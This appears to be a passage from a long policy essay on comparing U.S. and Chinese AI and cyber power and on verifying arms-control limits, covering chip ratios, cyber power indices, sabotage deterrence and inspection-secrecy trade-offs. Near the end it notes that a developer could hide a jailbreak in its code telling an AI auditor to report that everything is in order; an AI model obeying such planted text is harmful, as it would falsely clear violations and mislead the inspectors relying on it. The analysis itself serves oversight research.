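| Parity at the American level | 15.6 million | 15.6 million | China may grow nearly eightfold |
| Parity at China's level | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | The American companies give up 87 percent |

The United States would presumably prefer the first row and China the last. A ratio that favours the stronger side can still attract the weaker one if it comes with cuts, as it did for Japan in 1922. If both countries halved their number of chips, the ratio would stay the same, but the American surplus would fall from 13.6 million to 6.8 million.

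Rivals would also disagree about what to limit. A state with fewer chips gains most from a cap on chips. A state with less efficient training methods gains more from a cap on what models can do, because an equal cap on computation would leave it with the weaker model.

### Two rankings of cyber power

No public figures of this kind exist for cyber operations, because exploits are secret and hard to count. Researchers have tried to rank whole countries instead. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022), produced for Harvard's Belfer Center, compares 30 states. It lists eight objectives that a state might pursue by cyber means, including defence, foreign intelligence, domestic surveillance and destroying an enemy's infrastructure. It also uses 29 indicators of capability, from the number of military cyber staff to data privacy laws and the share of the population online.

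The index puts every indicator on a common scale, averages the ones that bear on each objective, and multiplies the average by a score for the state's intent to pursue that objective:

index score = sum over the eight objectives of (average capability × intent)

Voo and colleagues judged each state's intent from its national strategies, official rhetoric and the cyberattacks that others had attributed to it. They multiplied capability by intent, so two states that both scored 60 for destructive capability would receive 54 and 18 points if their intent scores were 0.9 and 0.3. Britain ranked around the middle of the 30 states for destructive capability but first for intent, which put it fourth overall for that objective.

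Multiplying capability by intent makes sense for predicting what a state will do, but it makes the index a poor basis for a limit because intent can change much faster than capability. Between 2020 and 2022, South Korea rose from 16th to 7th in the index and Vietnam from 20th to 8th, although Voo and colleagues found their capability steady. A state under a treaty cap could lower its score by publishing a milder strategy.

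The common scale causes another problem, because it runs from the lowest state to the highest. Suppose three states have 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 cyber staff, and so score 0, 50 and 100. If the largest expands to 18,000, the middle state's score falls to 25 even though it still has 6,000 staff. Voo and colleagues warn that a fall in the ranking doesn't mean a state has become weaker in absolute terms.

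The index also uses estimates of military cyber staff for nine countries, including Vietnam and North Korea, based on similar states or related indicators. In 2022 it began to score theft and extortion for money, and only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran received any points. Well-known ransomware groups reportedly work from Russia, but it got none because its government has never declared an intention to make money that way. The new category helped Iran climb from 22nd to 10th.

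The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research organisation in London, relied mainly on expert judgment when it assessed 15 states in *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021). C4ISRNET's *Who can match the US as a cyber superpower?* (2021) lists the seven categories it used, which include strategy, intelligence, security, dependence on digital technology and offensive capability. Each state gets a chapter of prose. The chapter on Britain, for example, praises its cyber security and intelligence agencies without giving either a score. A second volume added ten more states, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*.

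IISS sorted the states into three tiers. Only the United States qualified for the first tier, which requires world-leading strengths in every category. Second-tier states have such strengths in some categories, and third-tier states have strengths or potential strengths in some categories but significant weaknesses in others.

*Cyber Arms Watch* (Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues, 2022) covers only offensive capability. It gives each of 60 states two ratings from 0 to 5, one for what the government has disclosed and one for what outsiders believe it can do. The table compares the three assessments for seven states.

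| State | Rank of 30 (Voo and colleagues) | Tier (IISS) | Disclosed offence (Faesen and colleagues) | Perceived offence (Faesen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | One | 5 | 5 |
| China | 2 | Two | 3 | 5 |
| Russia | 3 | Two | 0 | 5 |
| Vietnam | 8 | Three | 0 | 3 |
| Iran | 10 | Three | 0 | 5 |
| Canada | 13 | Two | 3 | 2.5 |
| Israel | 19 | Two | 3 | 5 |

All three put the United States at or near the top but differ a great deal on the countries below it. Israel is the oddest case. Voo and colleagues rank it 19th overall and in the bottom third for destructive capability, yet outsiders rate its offensive capability as high as America's. Secrecy probably explains the difference, because Voo and colleagues used only public sources. They acknowledge that states that hide their capabilities will rank too low, and name Israel, China, Iran and North Korea as probable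 examples.

Perceptions are biased too, because Western governments and companies publish more accusations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea than those countries publish in return. Faesen and colleagues therefore had more evidence against those four states. Each state's rating also comes from its highest-rated source, so a single source can set it. Seven states reached the maximum of 5, and the scale can't separate them. This design is reasonable for measuring openness, which was the project's purpose, but a negotiator couldn't use it to find out whether Russia was ahead of China.

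Drawing on the IISS assessment, the *Financial Times* reported that China was at least a decade behind the United States. Beecroft (2021) warned in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* against taking comfort from this, because China's leaders were following a long-term strategy. Even the American lead is partly inferred, since IISS, according to Breaking Defense, thought that the United States probably had the most developed offensive capability but had hardly demonstrated it.

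### How weights decide a ranking

Better data would not remove all of these disagreements. Suppose two states agree that State A scores 80 for attack and 40 for defence, while State B scores 60 and 65. To say which is stronger, they still have to decide how much each measure counts.

| Weight on attack / defence | State A | State B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 68 | 61.5 | A |
| 56 / 44 | 62 | 62 | About even |
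| 40 / 60 | 56 | 63 | B |

If a treaty capped each side at 62 points, only A would be in breach under the 70/30 weights, and only B under the 40/60 weights.

Officials in A who worry about their own weak defences might use 40/60 and conclude that B is ahead. Officials in B who worry about A's attackers might use 70/30 and conclude that A is ahead. Both governments would sincerely believe they were the weaker side, and both could refuse a freeze for that reason.

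Expert judgments also involve weights, but these are harder to see. IISS wrote that to reach the first tier, Russia would have to improve its cyber security, win a larger share of the global digital market and probably develop better offensive tools. An American general worried about attacks on power stations might care only about the offensive tools. OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* criticises the tiers for depending on assumptions that IISS did not state.

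### How far apart are the United States and China in AI?

AI has better numbers, but they measure different things. The eight-to-one ratio in chips is uncertain because Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is wide, and the five American companies could have had anywhere from about five to ten times China's total. The ratio also depends on the unit, because counting China's H20 chips by memory speed instead of processing speed would raise China's total from 2 million to about 3.6 million, even with the other chips still counted by processing speed.

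Researchers often express the difference between models as a lag in months. They take the follower's current score and look up when the leader first reached it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka did this with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

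Which country appears to be ahead depends on which models are compared. China leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models, but its best open-weight model trails the best American closed models by about three months. The gap was wider in hacking, where Barry's October 2026 report for Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones.

Both studies compare open models with closed ones, and neither was meant to compare countries. Chinese and American companies alike can publish their best weights or keep them private. The studies also miss any system that a company or an army has not released. The measured lag between open and closed models depends on which tests go into the score, and a developer may widen it deliberately, as Moonshot did for hacking when it filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

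The value of a three-month lead is also hard to judge. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times as fast. A leader three months ahead would then make 30 months of progress, measured at the old speed, before the follower reached the leader's starting point. Without such a speedup, the follower may only have a slightly worse model for three months.

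A lead in AI models brings no military advantage until the armed forces use them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that using them takes secure supply chains for drones and changes to how armies are organised, as well as good software. An army that runs a year-old model in 10,000 drones could beat one that uses the newest model to draft reports. Outsiders might be able to count the drones, but they could hardly tell which model the drones ran or when an update had replaced it.

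The United States therefore has a large lead in chips and a smaller, less certain one in models, while the balance in military use is mostly hidden. Combining these into one figure would require weighting each of them, and the two governments have no more reason to agree on the weights than States A and B did.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to restrain rivals without first settling a ratio. They argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. If one state got far ahead, its rivals would fear domination, and if that state lost control of its system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to superintelligence. Since each state could expect this, none would try to build superintelligence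 alone.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The attacks would follow a ladder of increasing severity:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
- physical strikes on the same targets
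- wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would struggle to protect its data centres, because burying them would take three to five times as long as building them normally and a rival could sabotage the construction. They believe the threat of sabotage already exists and could keep the rivalry stable without long treaty negotiations. To maintain that stability, they recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a chatbot.

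Under the proposal, a government would need only a rough comparison with its rival. It would not have to know whether the rival had 8 or 10 million chips, but it would have to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeded. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why this may fail.

Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones. Progress could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to report it in time. It could happen at any of a dozen or more American companies, some with several sites, or at Chinese companies that are harder to infiltrate. Spies who can track a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the monitoring itself could make the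 rivalry worse.

A government might see a rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. It might also miss a new model design that needed few chips. If each of two governments had a 1 percent chance each month of mistaking ordinary activity for a bid for superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so within five years would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. A false alarm need not lead to a missile strike, but it could begin an escalation.

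Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that the target may not know it happened. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a developer who blames a failed run on bad luck will just try again, so the attack may cause some delay without deterring anyone.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the proposal into three claims and gives each a rough probability, using the United States as the leader:

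- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

The three probabilities multiply to about 25 percent. They are one researcher's judgment, but they show how an outcome that requires three fairly likely steps can still be unlikely. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all three would be only 51 percent.

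Delaney also sees a problem with red lines. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a distinct event, a state's training runs can grow a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down near NATO countries, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would. A rival could also start with small attacks to signal where its limit lies.

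Sabotage is therefore a doubtful substitute for verification. Delaney thinks a standoff would last only if each side could check that the other was not secretly racing ahead, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections. Few governments would welcome Delaney's further suggestion that supporters of the standoff should oppose the very highest level of data-centre security so that rivals can see in.

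### The argument that limits would help China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject negotiated limits altogether. Their article, which the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia published in July, calls it a "category error" to apply the methods of counting and capping weapons to AI. They regard AI as a general capability, like industrial strength, that depends on chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing attack at noon, and an inspector would see no change in what the company owned. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, with their editing.)

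They add that China would gain from limits in two ways. American courts and companies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China could ignore it. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements. They also cite President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace programme, because some of the civilian nuclear technology it shared ended up in weapons programmes.

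Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible while denying chips, chipmaking tools and expertise to China and its allies. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs could last five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg's point about general capability is a good argument against capping "AI" as a whole, but a weaker one against capping one input or one dangerous activity. They say that chips and electricity are not suited to inspections or ceilings, but their own policy requires officials to know where the chips are. They concede that people already get around export controls through smuggling and cloud services. A treaty register could be evaded in the same ways, but inspectors could enter declared Chinese data centres, which American customs officers cannot.

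Whether China would gain from slowing everyone down depends on the type of limit. Parity at China's level would set the United States back a great deal, as the table of chip rules shows. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would gain from it mainly by continuing to advance in secret. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether monitoring can detect cheating in time. The cited history is mixed evidence on that. Allied governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not act, more because they lacked the will than because they lacked good measurements. Better counting would not have helped them, and it would not help a future government that preferred to ignore violations.

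If Western control of chips is going to weaken in five to ten years, the United States also has a reason to negotiate early, because it can offer more and demand more in return while it is still ahead.

### Limits that do not require parity

Some limits make sense whoever is ahead, which is the strongest reply to Dodge and Hochberg. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set the same 150-kiloton ceiling for both countries without settling whose arsenal was stronger. An AI treaty could forbid any training run above a certain size unless both sides had reviewed its safety. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are sceptical of a general moratorium, suggest a narrower rule against releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Such a release would help terrorists equally in any country.

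To judge a limit of this kind, each state only has to compare its own position with and without the agreement. Suppose both governments think an unrestricted race has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, which each would count as a loss of 100 units, and that a limit would reduce the chance to 2 percent. Reducing the risk is then worth 8 units to each. The leader gives up an advantage it values at 5 units, and the follower gives up 1. The leader still gains 3 units and the follower 7, and they do not have to agree on which of them is stronger or by how much.

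The bargain fails if the leader values its advantage at 12, or if it thinks the chance of disaster was only 1 percent to begin with. Disagreements about such treaties are often about those two numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a risk above 10 percent. They contrast this with the three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton considered acceptable before the first nuclear test.

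A leader may also object that its rival gains more from the deal, even if both benefit. That matters a lot if the two expect to fight each other, and less if the disaster the deal is meant to prevent would ruin both. Negotiators can also reduce what the leader gives up. MIRI's draft, for example, exempts existing models, so the country with the best ones would keep them.

States still need some idea of their relative strength under these limits, because they have to judge what a secret violation could achieve. The leader has an advantage that Dodge and Hochberg overlook. Suppose China were six months behind and ran a hidden project at the normal pace while the United States kept to the limit. Inspectors would have about six months to find the project before it caught up. If the United States cheated instead, its lead would grow immediately. China would therefore need faster detection than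 the United States would, and would have more reason to insist on strict inspections.

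## How much can be inspected without giving away secrets?

Strict inspections put even a state that keeps its promises at risk. A Chinese inspector who entered an American data centre to look for hidden training would also learn how many chips its operator can run together, how they are connected and how often they fail. China could use that knowledge to improve its own data centres or to plan attacks on American ones. American inspectors in China would learn the same kinds of things.

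### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe this problem with a mathematical model. One state could secretly arm, and the other watches it. Under a deal, the first state gives up arming and receives concessions in return. If we ignore the lower value of gains that come later, it will keep the deal as long as:

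(p + d × (1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − k

- p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period.
- d is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- R is the value of the concessions.
- G is how much better off the state would be armed than caught and punished.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The concessions end if the other state detects the attempt early, or if the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons. Solving for d gives the lowest chance of detection that will deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

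More access raises the chance of detecting violations, but it also gives the inspecting state information it could use in a war or an arms race. The inspected state can safely allow access only up to the point where using that information would be worth more to the inspecting state than keeping the deal.

Suppose an attempt to arm costs 2 units and has a 10 percent chance of success, success is worth 100 units, and the concessions are worth 20. The chance of detection must then be at least 33 percent to deter the attempt. Suppose also that the deal is worth 10 units to the watching state, and that every 10 percentage points of detection gives that state information worth 2 units. Above 50 percent, the watching state would do better to break the deal, so both sides can accept any level between 33 and 50 percent. The table varies two of these invented numbers.

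| Chance that arming succeeds | Leak per 10 points of detection | Lowest detection that deters | Highest detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 units | 33% | 50% | Yes |
| 10% | 4 units | 33% | 25% | No |
| 20% | 2 units | 88% | 50% | No |
| 20% | 1 unit | 88% | 100% | Yes |

In the second and third rows, both states would be better off with a deal, but no level of inspection is acceptable because any access that would reassure the watching state would endanger the other.

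Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections leaked nothing, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. States could then allow perfect monitoring, so the watching state would see cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. Both sides would save the cost of arming while the deal held. Fear of cheating alone therefore can't explain why arms control is rare.

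A clear example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of revealing their weaknesses. The naval treaties of that period avoided this problem because ordinary espionage was enough to count large warships.

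These cases show that governments worried about leaks, but it is harder to show that the worry decided the outcome. The model also treats every alarm as correct, but Kimpson's power monitor raised an alarm on a chip that was doing nothing forbidden. False alarms could end a deal that both sides were keeping, or lead to extra inspections that leak more secrets. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

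How much inspection a treaty needs also depends on the type of limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden weapon matters less to a rival that already has 100. A ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs is also easier to check than a ban on turning them into weapons. The production plants are large and few, while the final work could happen quickly at many military bases, where inspectors would see other secrets.

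### Silos, laboratories, data centres and code

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They rated 24 military technologies on two properties. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control.

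Long-range missiles became easier to limit when they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing the number of missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both military and civilian sites. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits that each could check by satellite.

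Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a full ban on anti-satellite weapons was impossible to verify, and that the disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe's data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so placing an AI data centre among them takes some judgment.

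| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Yes, from their design and launch sites | Few uses | Satellites can do much of the checking |
| Plants that make nuclear fuel | No, because the same plant can supply a bomb | Few uses | States have accepted close inspection |
| Biotechnology | No, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons | Medicine, food and industry | Dead zone |
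| AI data centres | The building is visible, but the purpose of a job is not | Business, research, intelligence and the armed forces | Mostly in the dead zone |
| Cyber tools | No, because spies, attackers and testers use similar code | Almost everywhere that has computers | Dead zone |

The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing international verification system. Cyber tools are even harder to inspect, because they don't require the large equipment that biotechnology sometimes does.

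The largest AI data centres are hard to hide, but an operator can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without changing the building. Inspectors can't detect the switch without information from inside, where the same chips may also process military intelligence.

If states allowed large training runs only at data centres that did no military or intelligence work, inspectors would learn less about a state's other activities. AI training would then be more like nuclear fuel production, which states allow inspectors to examine closely because it reveals little about their other forces. The change would be expensive, because companies could no longer move chips freely between training and other work. It also would not protect the training methods, which are valuable secrets too.

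### How fear and doubt feed each other

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that problems of this kind reinforce each other in AI. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China could conduct training runs above a certain amount of computation only if they declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. Each country would have warning of what the other was doing, but both could still build more capable models.

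Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run technical office would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If something looked wrong, the office could ask for limited access to the site.

To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, the office might need data on how many chips were used, how they were connected, the network traffic and the training job. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can bring its chips together for one project and which sites do national-security work, so a government would try to restrict what it handed over. The other government would then be less sure that the first was complying, and its politicians and security agencies could use that doubt to demand more access, which would increase the first government's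 fear of spying.

AI can make it harder to allow inspections without exposing secrets, because it improves both detection and espionage. A program that detects a forbidden training run from electricity records may also be used to infer a company's development schedule from them. Governments also have to consider what future programs could reveal, since a rival could store the data and analyse it again years later.

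In the first row of the earlier table, each 10 points of detection leaked 2 units and a deal was possible. If AI doubled what a rival could learn from the same access, the leak would rise to 4 units and the deal would fail, as in the second row. But if AI also doubled the detection gained from that access, the leak per 10 points would return to 2 units and a deal would be possible again. The effect of AI on the prospects for agreement therefore depends on whether it improves detection or espionage faster, and nobody has measured that for a data centre.

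The cycle can also run in reverse. Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of negotiations over the INF Treaty and find that a deal with inspections became possible when both sides came to see the trade-off as mild. Daley describes a real danger, but his argument does not show that every attempt at such a deal will fail.

### Three inspections or seven

How much access a government demands depends on how much doubt it will tolerate. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so verifying a complete test ban would have required inspectors to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of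 the treaty, and the ban they signed that year left out underground tests.

Suppose the instruments left 20 unexplained events in a year, and one of them was a secret test. Three inspections of events chosen at random would have a 15 percent chance of including it, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If better instruments reduced the list to ten events, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 percent. A seismologist could estimate these chances but could not say which was high enough to deter a test, because that depended on how much the Soviet Union would gain from one and how much it feared being caught.

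Daley draws on the arms control scholar Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. The evidence limits what people can reasonably claim about monitoring, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In the debate over a complete test ban, for example, both sides made technical arguments, but these could not settle how much risk was acceptable. Opponents emphasised that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, assuming favourable rock and easy construction. Supporters emphasised the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught.

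Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks can block agreements mainly because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy one side's hawks would reveal too much for the other side's government to accept. If inspections revealed few secrets, governments could agree to enough of them to answer most objections.

This explanation fits 1963 only if Moscow thought three visits a year were safe and seven were not. That is possible, since every visit was a chance to spy, but political bargaining could explain the gap at least as well. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that politics can also make arms control possible, when domestic change such as a new leader or social unrest creates uncertainty.

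A limit on AI training would raise the same dispute. The parties would have to decide what size of hidden training run the monitoring must detect, how quickly and with what probability. Whatever they chose, an opponent of the limit could describe a slightly smaller run that might escape detection. Some of these objections would reveal real faults in the monitoring, while others would be impossible to satisfy. To tell them apart, the parties would need to agree on the required probability of detection before anyone proposed a particular way to cheat.

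### Giving inspectors only the answer

Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls "filterability". Inspectors should learn whether the treaty's limits are being met and as little else as possible, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In the model, this reduces how much secret information leaks at any given level of detection.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools can make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes one way to do this. States would install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, as a trusted cluster for analysing confidential data. According to the report, states could verify rules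 on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Both sides would have to trust the equipment. Many designs use a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip that makes Confidential Computing possible. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) finds it unclear whether its security assumptions are acceptable. These assumptions are harder to accept in a treaty than in business, because the computer's owner may be a government with skilled hackers and years to work on a single chip.

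Some recent proposals try to avoid relying on a chip that both sides trust. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, the inspected side keeps its data and gives the inspector only hashes, short codes that serve as fingerprints of the files. If the inspector later asks about part of the data, the inspected side answers in a format both agreed beforehand, and the inspector can use the hashes to check that nobody has altered the data since. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips. Neither design deals with data centres that the inspector doesn't know about.

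An inspection reveals the least when its only output is a yes or no. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) includes a case in which an AI system has to convince a possible business partner of a claim about a new drug. A partner who received a sample for testing could analyse it and copy the molecule. Giving treaty inspectors samples of training data or model weights creates the same risk of revealing secrets.

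Repeated yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot. Suppose inspectors know that a training run used between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and may ask whether it used more than any figure they choose. Each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so ten answers give the run's size to within about half a percent. A treaty can prevent this by fixing the question in advance, such as by letting inspectors ask only whether the run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP.

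In *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposal for supervising banks' lending models, ten pass-or-fail checks every quarter release at most 40 bits of information a year, one per yes-or-no answer, which is far too little to reconstruct a model. But some single answers are valuable, such as whether a certain data centre does military work. Daley adds that a series of reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments, even if each report contains almost no information.

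Many questions in a treaty, such as whether a developer's code contains a new training method, would be too vague to settle with a mathematical proof. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads the code inside a protected environment and answers a limited number of questions. The limit stops the inspector from rebuilding the code by asking about every part of it. One version sends some of the data to an outside AI company, which a rival government would be unlikely to accept.

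*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that AI systems could do this kind of confidential work within one to four years. It warned that the systems would need better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules. A developer could hide a jailbreak in its code that instructs the AI auditor to report that everything is in order.

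Companies have already used part of this approach. *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the first double-blind test of a proprietary AI model, which Google DeepMind introduced in August 2026. The aim was to keep the questions hidden from the model until the test began. The participants all wanted the test to work, so it is weak evidence of how well such an environment would withstand an operator trying to cheat.

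A treaty could also limit how long inspectors keep data, which would reduce the risk that a rival analyses old records with better programs. But a government cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy. Barring raw data from leaving the site protects secrets better, though inspectors would then have fewer records to check if a question arose later.

Daley cites recent work that demonstrated a method for measuring and reducing such leaks in six limited verification tasks. He cautions that this doesn't show that a whole inspection system would be safe against a hostile state.

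### Testing the methods first

Before the 1996 treaty that banned all nuclear tests, an international body called the Group of Scientific Experts spent about twenty years developing and trying out ways to verify a ban. The treaty's monitoring system later used some of these methods. Scientists from rival countries were therefore able to agree on what instruments could detect before their governments agreed on a limit.

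AI negotiators could not wait twenty years, because training methods change too fast. Daley recommends short rounds of testing, which might begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. Chip makers, cloud companies, laboratories, intelligence agencies and independent scientists would measure what each verification method detects, what secrets it exposes and how soon it gives a warning. They would agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to test, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it and publish the margin of error. Publishing full details of every successful way to cheat would help cheaters, so a panel trusted by both sides would review the most sensitive results and release only its conclusions.

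Tests like these could show that a method has, for example, a 60 percent chance of detecting a certain kind of hidden run. They would make it harder for an opponent to invent a new technical objection whenever the parties came close to agreement. But the United States and China would still have to decide whether 60 percent was enough, and either could reject the panel.

Careful filtering also can't control what a government learns elsewhere. Suppose an inspector's device reports only that a site kept to the rules in March. An intelligence agency could combine that report with job advertisements, shipping records and satellite images of new cooling equipment to work out that the site was preparing for a much larger run. The agency would have most of this information without a treaty, but the device would confirm the agency's guess about the site.

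Someone also has to act on a suspicious result. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, observes that states have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. It proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but any false alarm could then send inspectors into a sensitive site.

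The time needed to arrange access also matters. Daley notes that if a cheat finishes training a forbidden model and copies the weights before inspectors arrive, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Suppose the two sides need two weeks to agree on what inspectors may see. At the usual rate of work, 10,000 H100s take three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could complete four such runs in those two weeks. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about ten months. A higher cap therefore leaves more time to negotiate limited access, while a low cap requires monitoring that is already running inside the data centre when the cheating begins.

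## What can states agree on without a common measure?

A rule against attacking hospitals is much easier for governments that have only just resumed talks to accept than a rival's monitors in their data centres. Nobody has to value an exploit or count the operations in a training run, and states of very unequal strength can accept the same rule. They still have to agree on what counts as a breach, and somebody has to be able to detect one.

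### Forbidding acts instead of tools

Helene Pleil, a researcher at the ESMT business school in Berlin, and her colleagues argue for such rules in cyber operations. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* summarises their 2024 paper, which draws on earlier research and interviews with experts. They found some of the same obstacles as Borghard and Lonergan, and add that negotiators have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon, that security companies own many of the tools and would have to cooperate, and that governments are only now discovering the strategic value of these tools. The experts saw no chance of verifying a limit on tools because inspections would be too intrusive. Pleil concludes that states should ban certain actions.

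A ban on actions requires less intrusive inspection than a limit on capabilities. If malicious code shuts down a power station, the victim's engineers can examine the damaged machines without entering the attacker's network. Negotiators can also list protected targets without deciding which programs are weapons.

The victim still has to find out who did it. The code may have arrived through hijacked computers in a third country, or come from a company that sells the same tool to several governments. It also has to persuade other states, as Borghard and Lonergan warned, and the best evidence may be an intercepted message that would show the attacker how the victim listens. A state that is tempted to break the ban can therefore discount the punishment twice:

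expected punishment = chance the victim identifies the attacker × chance that other states believe it × cost of the punishment

Suppose an attacker would gain 20 units from an attack and lose 50 if punished. If the victim has a 70 percent chance of identifying the attacker and a 50 percent chance of convincing other states, the expected punishment is 17.5 units, which is less than the gain. Evidence that other states could check for themselves might raise the chance of convincing them to 80 percent. The expected punishment would then be 28 units, enough to deter the attack. A victim that can retaliate alone doesn't need to convince anyone, so the ban protects powerful states better than weak ones.

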